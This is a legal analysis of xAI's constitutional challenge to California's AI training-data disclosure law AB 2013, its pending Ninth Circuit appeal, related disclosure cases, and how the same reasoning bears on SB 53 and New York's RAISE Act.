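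CAIDP's other example concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It argues that removing certain kinds of training data is probably the best safeguard against misuse, and that without transparency the public cannot know whether a developer has done so. Topic nine would help a little, since it requires developers to describe any data cleaning and its purpose. But this argument concerns public safety rather than consumer choice, so California would have to claim an interest in public safety before a court could give the argument weight.

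### When every answer is yes

In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited a popular training dataset collected from the web and found a significant amount of information that could identify people, even after an attempt to remove it. They concluded that any large dataset of this kind may contain personal data. A yes-or-no answer about whether a dataset contains personal data might therefore reveal little.

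If so, nearly every developer that trains on the web will have to answer yes to topic seven. That would inform anyone who had assumed otherwise, but it would not help a buyer choose between two chatbots. To compare them, the buyer would need to know how much personal information, and what kind, each dataset contains and what the developer did about it. The description of data cleaning under topic nine might include some of this information.

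*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) compared the privacy policies of six leading AI developers, using criteria drawn mainly from California's privacy law. All six appeared to train on their users' chats by default, and four appeared to include children's chats. Some kept chats indefinitely. The policies often left out essential information, which is evidence for California that developers don't reliably volunteer it.

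The finding about children's chats also shows where AB 2013 falls short. Parents would presumably like to know which four companies train on those chats, but a developer's summary can accurately say that it trains on users' personal information without mentioning children. The Attorney General could try to insist on more detail, but that would strengthen xAI's argument that the law is vague or demands too much.

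The two studies are evidence that a problem exists, but neither measured compliance with AB 2013 or how people react to the summaries. To show that the law reduces the problem, California would need more direct evidence, such as an experiment in which some buyers see the summaries before choosing between AI systems and others don't.

### What companies have posted

The summaries already online are some of the best evidence of what the law achieves in practice. Popular AI describes OpenAI's as grouping data from across the company's systems into a few broad sources:

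- public material;
- data from partnerships;
- information from users and human trainers;
- synthetic data.

It says that OpenAI began collecting data around 2018. xAI's document also names broad groups, including public internet data and material from third parties.

These descriptions would be little help to a clinic that wants to know whether a model was trained on clinical literature, because "public material" could include a lot of it or very little. OpenAI's and xAI's categories also overlap so much that they hardly help anyone choose between the two companies. Grouping data across systems also makes it harder for a customer to choose between two models from the same company.

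Popular AI describes an illustrator who wonders whether Grok trained on one of her drawings. A summary may give her a source and collection period to check, but not a searchable list of works, because AB 2013 does not expressly require one.

xAI could cite all this as proof that the summaries don't help consumers. It would be awkward for the company to rely on its own document, however. A developer can't write a vague summary and then complain that the summary is too vague to be useful. OpenAI's is better evidence for xAI, since OpenAI did not sue and had less reason to make the law look pointless.

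California tells the courts that AB 2013 requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. Reading the law this narrowly helps the state answer complaints about cost and secrecy, but it also makes it harder to show that consumers gain much from the law.

### What disclosure would cost xAI

xAI complained about the expense of compliance as well as the loss of secrecy. Its motion said that the cost of cataloguing datasets rises with the age of the model, and that xAI could not recover the money from the state if it later won. But the motion gave no estimate in hours or dollars. In its complaint, as quoted by Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, the company called the burden "onerous and economically devastating".

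The nonprofit replied that xAI had never said what the burden was, had recently been worth $250 billion, and had already posted a disclosure without going out of business. The valuation shows that xAI can afford to comply, though not that the law is well designed. The posted disclosure is more informative, because it suggests that a short summary costs little to write. A detailed one would probably cost more, particularly for models whose engineers have moved on.

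In its motion, xAI uses legal data to illustrate how disclosure could help rivals. Any developer might think of using court websites, but fewer might think of Justia, a free legal database, or the Government Publishing Office. If xAI named a less obvious source, competitors could collect the same material and erase an advantage xAI had worked to create. According to Popular AI, xAI said in its reply brief on appeal that even a partial account of its sources could tip rivals off.

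That is plausible, but a disclosure that helps rivals can also help consumers. If a law firm learned that a model had trained on a wide range of government publications, it might prefer that model, and a rival developer might start using similar data. xAI argues that companies will stop looking for unusual data if they can't keep it to themselves, which would eventually leave consumers with worse models. This makes economic sense, but xAI presented it in its motion mainly to support the takings claim, which failed for other reasons.

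### Could California have asked for less?

The judge left the question of fit open. He wrote that xAI might be able to show that the summaries have "limited utility" for important consumer decisions, or that California's approach is "more extensive than necessary" to achieve transparency. The first possibility bears on whether the law directly advances the state's interest, so he left part of that question open too, despite his remark about credulity.

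xAI's most convincing example of overreach is the law's treatment of old models. By July 2025 the company had released three newer generations of Grok after Grok-1. Hardly anyone choosing an AI system today needs a summary for Grok-1. A law covering only models that people still use in significant numbers would serve consumers almost as well, and would spare developers the records that are hardest to reconstruct.

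California could defend the longer reach by relying on an interest other than serving consumers. The illustrator may care very much whether an old model trained on her drawings, even if nobody uses it any more, but she would be reading the summary as a possible victim of copyright infringement rather than as a customer. The state would have to show that protecting people like her was one of its purposes, and the references to copyright in the legislative history would help.

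California could also have let developers withhold trade secrets, as Oregon does under the law in *Stolfi*. It could have dropped the requirement to disclose the number of data points, which matters a lot to competitors and probably little to most buyers. Under *Fox*, the existence of such alternatives doesn't invalidate the law, because a reasonable fit is enough. The legislature had already made some concessions, such as dropping sample values from the required disclosures. These suggest that it considered the burden on companies, but they don't show that it got the balance right.

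A court could block only part of the law. For example, it could stop California from requiring disclosures about xAI's discontinued models but let the state keep requiring them for current ones.

### A possibility, a likelihood and a finding

The judge concluded that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits under Central Hudson" but not a likelihood. A likelihood of success means, roughly, that the plaintiff will probably win, while a distinct possibility is a real chance that falls short of that. Courts don't attach percentages to these terms, so a distinct possibility could mean a one-in-four chance or one only slightly worse than even.

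The Ninth Circuit used to allow some preliminary injunctions when a plaintiff faced only a "possibility" of irreparable harm. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a case about the Navy's use of sonar near whales, the Supreme Court called that too lenient and required the harm to be likely. A year later, in *Nken v. Holder*, the Court said that a mere possibility of success is not enough to put an order on hold during an appeal. Judge Bernal's word "distinct" suggests that he took xAI's case seriously, but xAI lost because he found only a "possibility" of success.

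Judge Bernal thought it was too early to say whether X.AI or California would probably win. He described the information before him as "insufficient" for a finding of likelihood, and wrote about California's interests, "It simply remains to be seen."

Several accounts make the ruling sound more favourable to the state than it was. The Volokh Conspiracy introduced this part of the order as a holding that the law is "likely constitutional", but the passage it quoted contains no such holding. MLex described the decision under appeal as "upholding" AB 2013.

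The words "under Central Hudson" also matter because xAI's chances depend on which test the court applies. They would be worse under Zauderer and much better under strict scrutiny. MLex left those words out when it quoted the sentence on the day of the ruling.

### Who has to fill the gaps?

The judge's reasoning about evidence contains a tension. He wrote that "the State must establish" that its law meets the Central Hudson test, but he counted the lack of information against xAI when he applied it.

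On a record this thin, the motion could depend on whether xAI has to prove that the law goes too far or California has to prove that it doesn't. If neither side can prove whether a shorter summary would serve consumers equally well, the side with the burden of proof loses.

At trial, California would bear the burden of justifying the law. A plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction normally has to justify that unusual relief. But in *Gonzales v. O Centro* (2006), a case about a religious group's use of a hallucinogenic tea, the Supreme Court held that each side bears the same burden at this early stage as it would at trial. The Ninth Circuit applied a similar rule to speech in *Thalheimer v. City of San Diego* (2011), a challenge to limits on campaign money. A plaintiff first has to make a colourable (plausible) claim that a law infringes its First Amendment rights, and the government then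 has to justify the law.

xAI could easily meet the first requirement, since AB 2013 compels it to publish information it wants to withhold. On that reading of *Thalheimer*, California then had to show that its law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than it reasonably needs to. The judge's statement that fit remained to be seen looks like a finding that the state had not yet done so.

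In *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), the Supreme Court considered a federal law meant to keep online pornography from children. The plaintiffs proposed less restrictive methods, such as filtering software, and the Court said they were likely to win unless the government showed that those methods would work less well. xAI likewise proposed its model cards as an alternative. But *Ashcroft* applied strict scrutiny, under which a law usually fails if there is a better alternative, whereas the *Central Hudson* test gives a state more freedom to choose its own method.

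California has a partial answer in *Florida Bar v. Went For It* (1995), which upheld a limit on lawyers' letters to accident victims. The Supreme Court said there that a state doesn't always need a formal study and can sometimes rely on history, consensus and common sense. Judge Bernal appealed to common sense when he commented that xAI's argument strained credulity, and that may be enough to show that some consumers would benefit. Common sense is less helpful in deciding whether buyers need disclosures on all twelve topics, or need them for models from 2023.

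xAI did little to press the point in its opening motion. The motion said that California "must show" that AB 2013 is narrowly tailored, so it put the burden of justifying the law on the state. But it did not cite *Thalheimer*, and it did not argue that gaps in the evidence should count against California at this stage. It also began by listing what "xAI must show" to obtain an injunction, including a substantial likelihood of success.

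### An easier route to an injunction

The Ninth Circuit sometimes grants a preliminary injunction to a plaintiff who has not shown a likelihood of success. In *Alliance for the Wild Rockies v. Cottrell* (2011), an environmental group wanted to stop logging in a burned Montana forest. The court held that "serious questions" about the merits can be enough if denying the injunction would hurt the plaintiff far more than granting it would hurt the defendant. The plaintiff must still show that irreparable harm is likely and that an injunction is in the public interest.

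A distinct possibility of winning sounds much like a serious question. xAI could also argue that the hardship was one-sided, because no later judgment can make published information secret again, while California would only have to wait for one company's summary.

A judge could reasonably have refused the injunction under this approach too, because the balance of harms did not clearly favor xAI. The company had already posted a disclosure that, by its own account, revealed no trade secrets, and the Attorney General had not demanded a longer one. An injunction would have protected xAI against a demand that might never come. It would also have stopped the state from enforcing a law its legislature had passed, which courts treat as a real harm.

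xAI's opening motion did not mention serious questions, and neither do the extracts from the order that The Volokh Conspiracy published. The company asked for relief because it was likely to win, and its arguments about the public interest and the balance of hardships leaned heavily on that likelihood. If xAI did not raise the alternative later in the trial court, the Ninth Circuit could refuse to consider it on appeal.

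## What could the higher courts change?

xAI's appeal, No. 26-1591, asks the Ninth Circuit for the injunction that Judge Bernal refused. The appeals judges owe no deference to his view of the law, so his choice of the Central Hudson test could fall even if xAI loses again. Two other cases could also change the law he relied on. In one, drug makers are asking the Supreme Court to overturn *Stolfi*. In the other, the Ninth Circuit ruled on California's climate disclosure laws nine days before it heard xAI's argument.

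### The appeal so far

A party normally must wait for a final judgment to appeal, but federal law allows immediate appeals of orders that grant or refuse an injunction. xAI filed its opening brief on 14 May 2026 and is still pressing its takings and vagueness claims as well as its speech claim. California answered on 15 July. The Knight Institute and Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology filed their amicus briefs a week later, and xAI replied on 4 September.

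Judge Bernal has paused the case in his court until the appeal is over, according to Popular AI. The pause spares both sides the expense of litigating a case that the Ninth Circuit might change, but it also keeps them from gathering the evidence he said was missing. AB 2013 remains in force in the meantime, so the delay is harder on xAI than on the state.

New research can't easily make up for the missing evidence, because an appeals court normally works from the record that the trial judge had. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology cited a paper on information gaps in AI markets, but it came out in April 2026, a month after the order. The appeals judges may read it as background, but it can't show that Judge Bernal misjudged the evidence he had.

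### How an appeals court reviews a refused injunction

The standard of review, "abuse of discretion", is easier to meet than it sounds. A judge who applies the wrong legal rule has abused his discretion, even if the mistake was reasonable. In *United States v. Hinkson* (2009), an enlarged Ninth Circuit panel explained that appeals judges decide for themselves whether the trial judge identified the right rule. If he did, they accept his application of it unless it was illogical, implausible or without support in the record.

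Most of xAI's speech arguments raise largely legal questions, such as whether a training-data summary is commercial speech and whether strict scrutiny, *Central Hudson* or *Zauderer* applies. The appeals judges would give more weight to a factual finding, such as one about how hospitals or law firms use the summaries, but Judge Bernal made hardly any. The Supreme Court also held in *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union* (1984) that appeals judges in speech cases must independently examine the record on the points that decide whether the First Amendment protects the speaker, even if the trial judge has made findings on them.

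An appeals court can uphold an order on any ground that the record supports, even if the lower court relied on a different one. California already had the result it wanted, so it could argue for the Zauderer standard in July without filing an appeal of its own.

The Ninth Circuit panel has less freedom with the court's own precedents. Its three judges must follow the court's earlier published decisions unless the Supreme Court or an enlarged panel has superseded them. They can't overrule *Stolfi*, but they can read it narrowly by accepting xAI's argument that it covers only reports to a government agency. They are also bound by *X Corp.*, which favours xAI, and by *CTIA*, which favours California.

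### Two questions at the argument

Judges Rawlinson, Smith and Forrest heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. Judge Johnnie Rawlinson asked whether citizens might reasonably want to know what goes into AI models, which suggests some sympathy for disclosure. It is hard to deny that they might, but that would not be enough under Central Hudson, which requires California to show that the information does more than satisfy curiosity.

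Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI, which credits Reuters. xAI had raised the same problem with the Supreme Court. California's safest answer would be Judge Koh's requirement in *Stolfi* that the information have no independent expressive meaning, because requiring only that it be useful to consumers would set hardly any limit.

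The text of AB 2013 complicates the answer more than the case law does, because it lists twelve topics but says disclosure is "not limited to" them. A judge who accepted Koh's limit could still ask what the statute forbids the Attorney General to demand. California could reply that xAI has not faced any demand beyond the list.

Judges' questions at oral argument are weak evidence of how they will vote, partly because judges often press the side they lean toward to test its position. The court had not published a decision by 28 November and has no deadline for doing so.

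### A split decision on climate reports

The climate case concerns two laws that Governor Newsom signed in 2023. SB 253 makes companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue report their greenhouse gas emissions every year, if they do business in California. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) sets out the three kinds of emissions it covers:

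- Scope 1, from sources the company owns or controls;
- Scope 2, from the electricity, steam, heating or cooling it buys;
- Scope 3, from everything else upstream and downstream, such as its suppliers' factories and its customers' use of its products.

SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a report every two years on the financial risks they face from climate change.

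Business and farming groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, sued in 2024, arguing among other things that both laws compel speech. A trial judge in Judge Bernal's district refused a preliminary injunction in August 2025. The Ninth Circuit then put SB 261 on hold while it considered the appeal. At the argument on 9 January 2026, the judges focused on whether the laws compel speech and whether that speech is commercial, according to JD Supra's *Ninth Circuit Oral Argument Highlights* (2026).

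The ruling, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, came on 9 November. The panel refused to block Scope 1 and Scope 2 reporting, but held that Scope 3 reporting and the whole of SB 261 probably violate the First Amendment. The first Scope 1 and 2 reports were due the next day, and WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) told companies that the decision did not change that obligation. The Chamber called the outcome a victory, while Bonta's office defended the laws (The Dispute Index, *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit*, 2026). Stempel's *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (2026) described the ruling as a setback for the state and only a "partial victory" for its opponents.

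The outcome weakens xAI's broadest argument, that every order to disclose facts must survive strict scrutiny. If that were the rule, it would be difficult to explain why the panel let Scope 1 and Scope 2 reporting go ahead. Training data is also more closely connected to a particular sale than a company's total emissions are, because a customer who uses Grok is using something that xAI made from the data.

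The audience for the reports does not explain the split either. SB 253 requires companies to report all three scopes through the same state programme, so Scope 3 would have survived with the others if reporting to the government were enough to save a disclosure. That makes xAI's distinction between reports to an agency and statements to the public less important. But xAI can point out that SB 261, the law that failed entirely, requires companies to publish their reports on their own websites, as AB 2013 does.

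In effect, the ruling distinguishes what a company can measure about its own operations from what it must estimate about other people's or predict about its own future. Most of the twelve topics in AB 2013 fall into the first, safer category. A developer knows, for example, when it began collecting data and whether it bought a licence. The two topics about purposes require some explanation, but no forecast.

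A developer that fine-tunes another company's model may be in a position closer to that of a company reporting Scope 3 emissions. It has to describe training data it never saw, and it depends on what the original developer will tell it. xAI can't rely on that difficulty, because Judge Bernal found that it had not alleged using other developers' systems. A small firm that builds on another company's model would have a better claim.

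The climate ruling also matters because the panel divided a single statute, letting California enforce part of SB 253 but not the rest. The judges in xAI's case could do the same, for example by blocking the disclosure requirements on the two topics about purposes, or by limiting required disclosures to the twelve listed topics. The climate ruling is a published opinion, so it binds them unless the Ninth Circuit rehears that case with an enlarged panel or the Supreme Court intervenes.

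### The drug makers' petition

PhRMA lost in the Ninth Circuit on 26 August 2025 and failed to get a rehearing that October. It petitioned the Supreme Court on 20 February 2026, in a case now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*. The Court rejects nearly all of the thousands of petitions it receives each year, so the steps it has since taken on this one are informative.

Oregon waived its right to respond, which states often do when they expect the Court to deny a petition. On 30 March, four days after xAI filed its supporting brief, the Court asked Oregon to respond. The state asked for until 12 June, and PhRMA filed a response to that request. According to the docket in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Sean O'Day* (2026), the Court gave Oregon until 29 May, which left the justices time to consider the petition before their summer recess.

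On 22 June the justices invited the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government in the Supreme Court, to say whether they should hear the case. This is the latest reported step. According to Moreno (2026), in *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*, the drug makers complain that Oregon forces them to justify their prices and puts their trade secrets at risk.

Morgan (2026), a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which campaigns for business interests, wrote that the Court issues about a dozen such invitations a term. Morgan quoted an estimate that it eventually grants "roughly 70-75%" of these cases. That seems too high, because the justices usually follow the Solicitor General's recommendation, which is often to deny. Still, an invitation shows that they are taking the petition seriously, and xAI has a far better chance of seeing *Stolfi* reviewed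 than it did in February.

The federal government's advice is hard to predict. It might agree with PhRMA that Oregon asks companies to justify themselves. But federal agencies administer many disclosure rules, from nutrition labels to company accounts, and a ruling that exposed them all to strict scrutiny would make them much harder to defend. The Solicitor General could therefore support a narrow win for the drug makers, or advise the Court to wait for a case that raises fewer questions.

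If the Court refuses to hear the case, *Stolfi* stays in place, although a refusal doesn't mean that the justices agree with it. If they take it, much would depend on their reasoning. A decision that followed Judge Bea's dissent might let companies keep their reasons for a price increase private but leave states free to demand plain facts about a product. Judge Bernal's reasoning could survive that decision, though there would be some doubt about the topics that cover purposes, and about facts that sellers don't normally mention, such as the number of data points. A decision adopting xAI's view that a silent company is not engaged in commercial speech would remove the basis of his ruling.

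Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology tried to guard against this in a footnote to its brief. The nonprofit said that its argument would hold even if the Supreme Court took the Oregon case, because it rests independently on *CTIA* and *American Beverage*. The argument would survive a narrow ruling about prices but not a broad one, because *CTIA* also treats a notice as commercial speech when the shopkeeper would rather say nothing. The footnote also wrongly describes No. 25A806 as a pending application to put *Stolfi* on hold. According to the docket, it was a request for more time to file the petition, and Justice Elena Kagan had granted it in January.

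The climate appeal took ten months from argument to decision. At the same pace, xAI's would take until September 2027. By then, the Supreme Court could have ruled on Oregon's law or be about to hear the case. The Ninth Circuit panel may wait for that ruling. If the panel rules first, the losing side can ask the Supreme Court to hold its petition until the Oregon case is over and then send the dispute back to the Ninth Circuit to reconsider.

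### If xAI loses again

The panel's simplest course would be to uphold the order under Central Hudson, agreeing that the summaries are probably commercial speech and that xAI had not shown that the law would probably fail that test. If the opinion were published, the classification would bind trial judges in the nine western states that the Ninth Circuit covers. An unpublished decision would settle the injunction request for xAI and California but set no precedent.

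Nearly all of Judge Bernal's reasoning would survive such a decision, including the parts that favour xAI. The case would go back to him, the pause would end, and California would still have to prove that the summaries help consumers and that it had not asked for too much. Nothing he wrote in March about xAI's prospects would bind him at trial. The Supreme Court explained in *University of Texas v. Camenisch* (1981) that findings and conclusions at the injunction stage are provisional, because judges make them quickly and on incomplete evidence.

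The panel could also hold that AB 2013 survives *Central Hudson* for now, without deciding whether the law only had to satisfy *Zauderer*. The court did something similar in *Stolfi*. This would be cautious, but both sides would have to prepare for trial without knowing how much California has to prove.

California and its supporters would gain much more from a decision under *Zauderer*. It would leave Judge Bernal's classification of the summaries in place, but it would displace his discussion of *Milavetz* and remove most of the uncertainty about whether the state could have required less disclosure. xAI would also lose the sentence in the order that helps it most, because the judge found a "distinct possibility" of success only "under Central Hudson". To apply *Zauderer*, the panel would have to decide whether the topics about purposes are purely factual, and explain why a test that developed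 around advertisements and shop counters covers a page on a company's website.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology told the court that the reasoning in its decision, "not merely its result", would matter for the regulation of AI. For example, xAI would have no injunction after either kind of loss, but a loss under Central Hudson would still leave it with a lawsuit worth pursuing.

### If the panel sends the case back

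An appeals court can vacate a ruling and tell the trial judge to reconsider, without deciding who should win. The panel would have little reason to do that merely because it preferred the Zauderer test. Judge Bernal used a test that was harder on California, so choosing the wrong one would not have hurt xAI.

The burden of proof would be a better reason to overturn the refusal of the injunction. If the panel thinks that California already had to justify AB 2013 at the injunction stage, then Judge Bernal was wrong to hold gaps in the evidence against xAI. His conclusion that the information was "insufficient" would then support xAI. The panel could ask him to decide the motion again with the burden on California, and perhaps to let both sides add evidence first. His treatment of commercial speech would still stand.

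xAI's difficulty is that it barely raised the point in its opening motion in the trial court, and appeals judges are reluctant to fault a colleague for overlooking an argument that nobody made. They do have discretion to consider a purely legal question for the first time on appeal. AB 2013 would stay in force during the second round unless the panel ordered otherwise.

### If xAI wins

To apply strict scrutiny, the panel would have to conclude that the summaries are not commercial speech. It would need to distinguish *Stolfi*, probably on the ground that Oregon's drug makers report to an agency, and to treat AB 2013 as closer to the content-moderation law in *X Corp.* This would reject the most important part of Judge Bernal's speech analysis. It would leave in place his finding that xAI had standing and his premise that a duty to speak directly to the public generally faces strict scrutiny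 unless the speech is commercial. The panel would not need to decide whether he was right to reject the claim of viewpoint discrimination.

The panel would still have to consider irreparable harm, the balance of hardships and the public interest. It could return those questions to Judge Bernal, but in speech cases courts tend to decide them the same way as the merits. In *X Corp.*, the Ninth Circuit told the trial judge to issue an injunction, and in early 2025 California agreed in a settlement not to enforce the provisions on controversial content. An early defeat can therefore end a law in practice without a trial.

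xAI could also win under Central Hudson if the panel thought that AB 2013 plainly asks for too much, with the summaries for abandoned models as the obvious target. Or it could win on vagueness, which would give it an injunction and leave the compelled speech question where Judge Bernal left it.

In July, people on California's side told Transformer they did not expect xAI to win. Rashkovich thought the courts would probably favour the state. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the groups that joined the nonprofit's brief, put the company's chances at "probably pretty low". Both spoke before the same court blocked SB 261. But its refusal to block Scope 1 and 2 reporting gives their view some support, because those reports resemble training-data summaries more than an essay on climate risk does.

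Even a complete victory for xAI would not suspend AB 2013 for other developers. The speech claim concerns the law's effect on xAI alone, and in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) the Supreme Court told federal judges not to issue injunctions broader than the plaintiffs need. OpenAI and Anthropic would still have to keep their summaries online. The companies could safely remove them only after winning their own suits or after California stopped enforcing the law.

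## Would the same reasoning protect other AI transparency laws?

Judge Bernal's reasoning would help a state defend a law that makes AI companies publish plain facts about products on the market. It would help less in defending California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which make the largest developers explain how they handle catastrophic risks. Those laws require developers to provide judgements as well as facts, and much of the information matters to people who will never use the product. Colorado's AI Act, which xAI challenged in April 2026, was even harder to defend, and the state has since replaced it.

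### What helped AB 2013

The judge did not offer a checklist, but five features of AB 2013 either shaped his reasoning or made the law easier to defend:

- Developers mostly have to report facts, such as where their data came from and when they collected it.
- Each summary describes a system that the developer offers to the public.
- People can use the summary to choose between that system and a competitor's.
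- A high-level summary is enough.
- Nothing in the law tells developers how to build their models. The judge saw no plan "to regulate or censor models" according to their data.

The summaries' link to a product and its users mattered most, because it made them commercial speech and so ruled out strict scrutiny. Their low level of detail is a more doubtful advantage. It keeps the burden light, but the judge also thought such general summaries might be of limited use.

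California also benefited from xAI's weak argument. The judge complained of the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law. A developer that described its own datasets and losses might do better, even against a law with all five features.

xAI has since made the third feature easier to defend. In xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the Colorado case five weeks after the California ruling, the company said that models trained on narrow data "perform poorly" and can handle only a limited range of tasks. That is hard to square with its claim in California that a description of the data tells customers nothing useful.

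The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, comes closest to AB 2013. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, the bill would have the Federal Trade Commission set disclosure rules for high-impact models. Developers would have to say where their training data comes from, how they train their models and whether they collect data from users. Judge Bernal's reasoning fits the disclosures about data sources and user data well. Training methods are more sensitive, so a rule about them would probably need to limit how much detail developers must disclose.

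### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier" models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its most demanding requirements apply to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk and what it does to reduce that risk. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must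 involve one of a few listed dangers, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons or escaping its developer's control.

Every frontier developer must also publish a report when it releases a new model, with basic details such as the release date, the languages it supports and its intended uses. Large developers must add a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. Only the state receives reports of "critical safety incidents" and large developers' summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The Attorney General can seek civil penalties for violations (Morrison Foerster, 2025), whereas AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own.

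Governor Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but it gives them 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually allows 15 days. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the act, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

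SB 53 is a useful test of Judge Bernal's reasoning because its duties depart from AB 2013 in different ways.

| Duty | Fact or judgement? | About a product on offer? | Who receives it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2013 training-data summary | Mostly fact | Yes | The public |
| SB 53 basic details of a new model | Fact | Yes | The public |
| SB 53 safety framework | Fact about company policy | Only partly | The public |
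| SB 53 summary of a new model's catastrophic risks | Both | Yes | The public |
| SB 53 incident report | Mostly fact | Not always | The state |
| SB 53 summary of risks from internal use | Both | No | The state |

The basic details should survive a First Amendment challenge, since a list of supported languages is as ordinary a product fact as any that AB 2013 requires developers to disclose. A court could strike down the risk summaries and leave the basic details in place.

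### Is a catastrophic risk assessment a fact?

Suppose a developer gives its model 200 questions about handling dangerous viruses. The model answers 140 correctly, and a group of trained biologists averages 120. The developer still concludes that the model would not help an attacker much, because the hardest part of making a weapon is the laboratory work. The scores are facts, but the conclusion is a prediction, and another expert could look at the same scores and disagree.

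Under Sokhansanj and Arnold's distinction between facts and judgements, requiring a developer to summarise test results is legally safer than requiring it to state a conclusion about risk. xAI would draw the same line, but with stricter consequences. In its Colorado complaint, it argued that the word "purely" in "purely factual" excludes any "predictive judgment". If that is right, the developer's conclusion could not qualify for the Zauderer test, however carefully the company worded it.

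California could reply that SB 53 only requires a company to report what it concluded. "We judged the risk to be low" is true if the company did judge it to be low, even if that judgment was wrong. The Supreme Court made a similar point about securities law in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), observing that a statement of opinion asserts at least one fact, that the speaker holds the opinion. SB 53 seems to reflect this distinction, since it prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

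Ninth Circuit precedent weakens this reply. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the court considered a California law that required online services to report on the risks their products pose to children and how they would reduce them. The court applied strict scrutiny because the law required businesses to "opine on" the risk that children would see harmful content. It treated the reports as compelled opinion even though a company could have truthfully said what it thought about that risk, too.

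There is a decent argument for treating SB 53 differently. Sokhansanj and Arnold point out that deciding which content is "harmful" means judging other people's speech, which raises censorship concerns. SB 53 is about deaths, injuries and damage, and a company can assess whether its model would help someone make a weapon without ranking lawful opinions. xAI would probably reject this distinction. It told the Colorado court that every choice it makes in developing Grok is "an expressive act", which would presumably include a decision to make Grok refuse questions about viruses.

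Scientific disagreement is another difficulty. It led courts to block California's acrylamide and glyphosate warnings, and researchers also disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Health warnings have fared better where the danger is well established. Sokhansanj noted that the Supreme Court declined to review a ruling that upheld graphic cigarette warnings as factual and uncontroversial.

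But SB 53 does not make anyone repeat a warning written by the state. A company that thinks the danger is exaggerated can say so in its published assessment, and it sets its own thresholds for deciding when a capability is dangerous. California does impose some framing by defining a catastrophe, but hardly anyone would dispute that 50 deaths in one incident would be a disaster. So the disclosures are less controversial than the glyphosate warning, even though the underlying science is less settled.

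### Information for people who aren't customers

Some buyers would read a risk assessment before choosing a model. A bank, for example, might want to know how well a developer protects its systems from attackers. If usefulness to buyers were enough to make a disclosure commercial speech, most of SB 53's public disclosures would qualify.

The law's purpose weighs against treating its risk assessments as commercial speech. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), legislators said that they wanted more transparency and that "collective safety" would depend partly on developers taking due care. If a model helps someone release a virus, the victims may never have used the model. A risk assessment therefore has meaning for people with no interest in buying, whereas Oregon's drug-price reports qualified as commercial speech in *Stolfi* partly because they had no such meaning. The more convincingly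 California argues that everyone has a stake in these risks, the harder it is to argue that the information matters only in a sale. The Ninth Circuit's decision in November to block reports on climate-related financial risk is also a bad sign for the risk summaries.

The safety framework may be easier to defend than the assessments because it states a company's policy in the company's own words. When the Ninth Circuit blocked California's content-moderation law in *X Corp.*, it suggested that a state could still require platforms to disclose their existing policies.

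But SB 53 requires more than disclosure. A company has to write a safety framework and follow it, so it can't comply by saying that it has no safety policy. This departs from the fifth feature of AB 2013, since the state is regulating what developers do. That isn't necessarily a disadvantage, because courts allow states to regulate conduct in ways that incidentally require some speech. California could argue that publishing the framework is part of regulating a dangerous activity. Chemical plants have had to give the federal government risk plans, including worst-case accident scenarios, since 1999. California would have to persuade a court that training a frontier model is more like running a chemical plant than writing a book.

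If the argument failed and strict scrutiny applied, SB 53 would still be more likely to survive than AB 2013. Preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest, but helping people choose a chatbot probably isn't. SB 53 also confines its heaviest duties to a few rich companies and lets them redact trade secrets from what they publish. Sokhansanj called such redaction provisions a "safety valve", though they may leave the public with less information.

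xAI suggested a less restrictive method in Colorado, which was for the state to test models itself and publish what it finds. That works reasonably well for a public chatbot, but the state can't test a model that a company uses only internally, or discover a company's security plans by asking its chatbot questions.

### Reports that only the state receives

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to report catastrophic risk assessments to the state (ZwillGen, 2025). These include assessments of models used only inside the company, which developers normally send to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months. This duty differs greatly from the one in AB 2013, because there may be no product on offer, no customer and no public statement.

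Judge Bernal's ruling would not protect a law requiring confidential reports, but it would not automatically trigger strict scrutiny either. He treated strict scrutiny as the starting point for laws that make companies speak directly to the public, and a confidential report does not do that. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the D.C. Circuit rejected an investment manager's First Amendment objection to giving regulators a list of its holdings. The regulator was the only audience, and the court compared the filing to the many routine disclosures a government needs to function.

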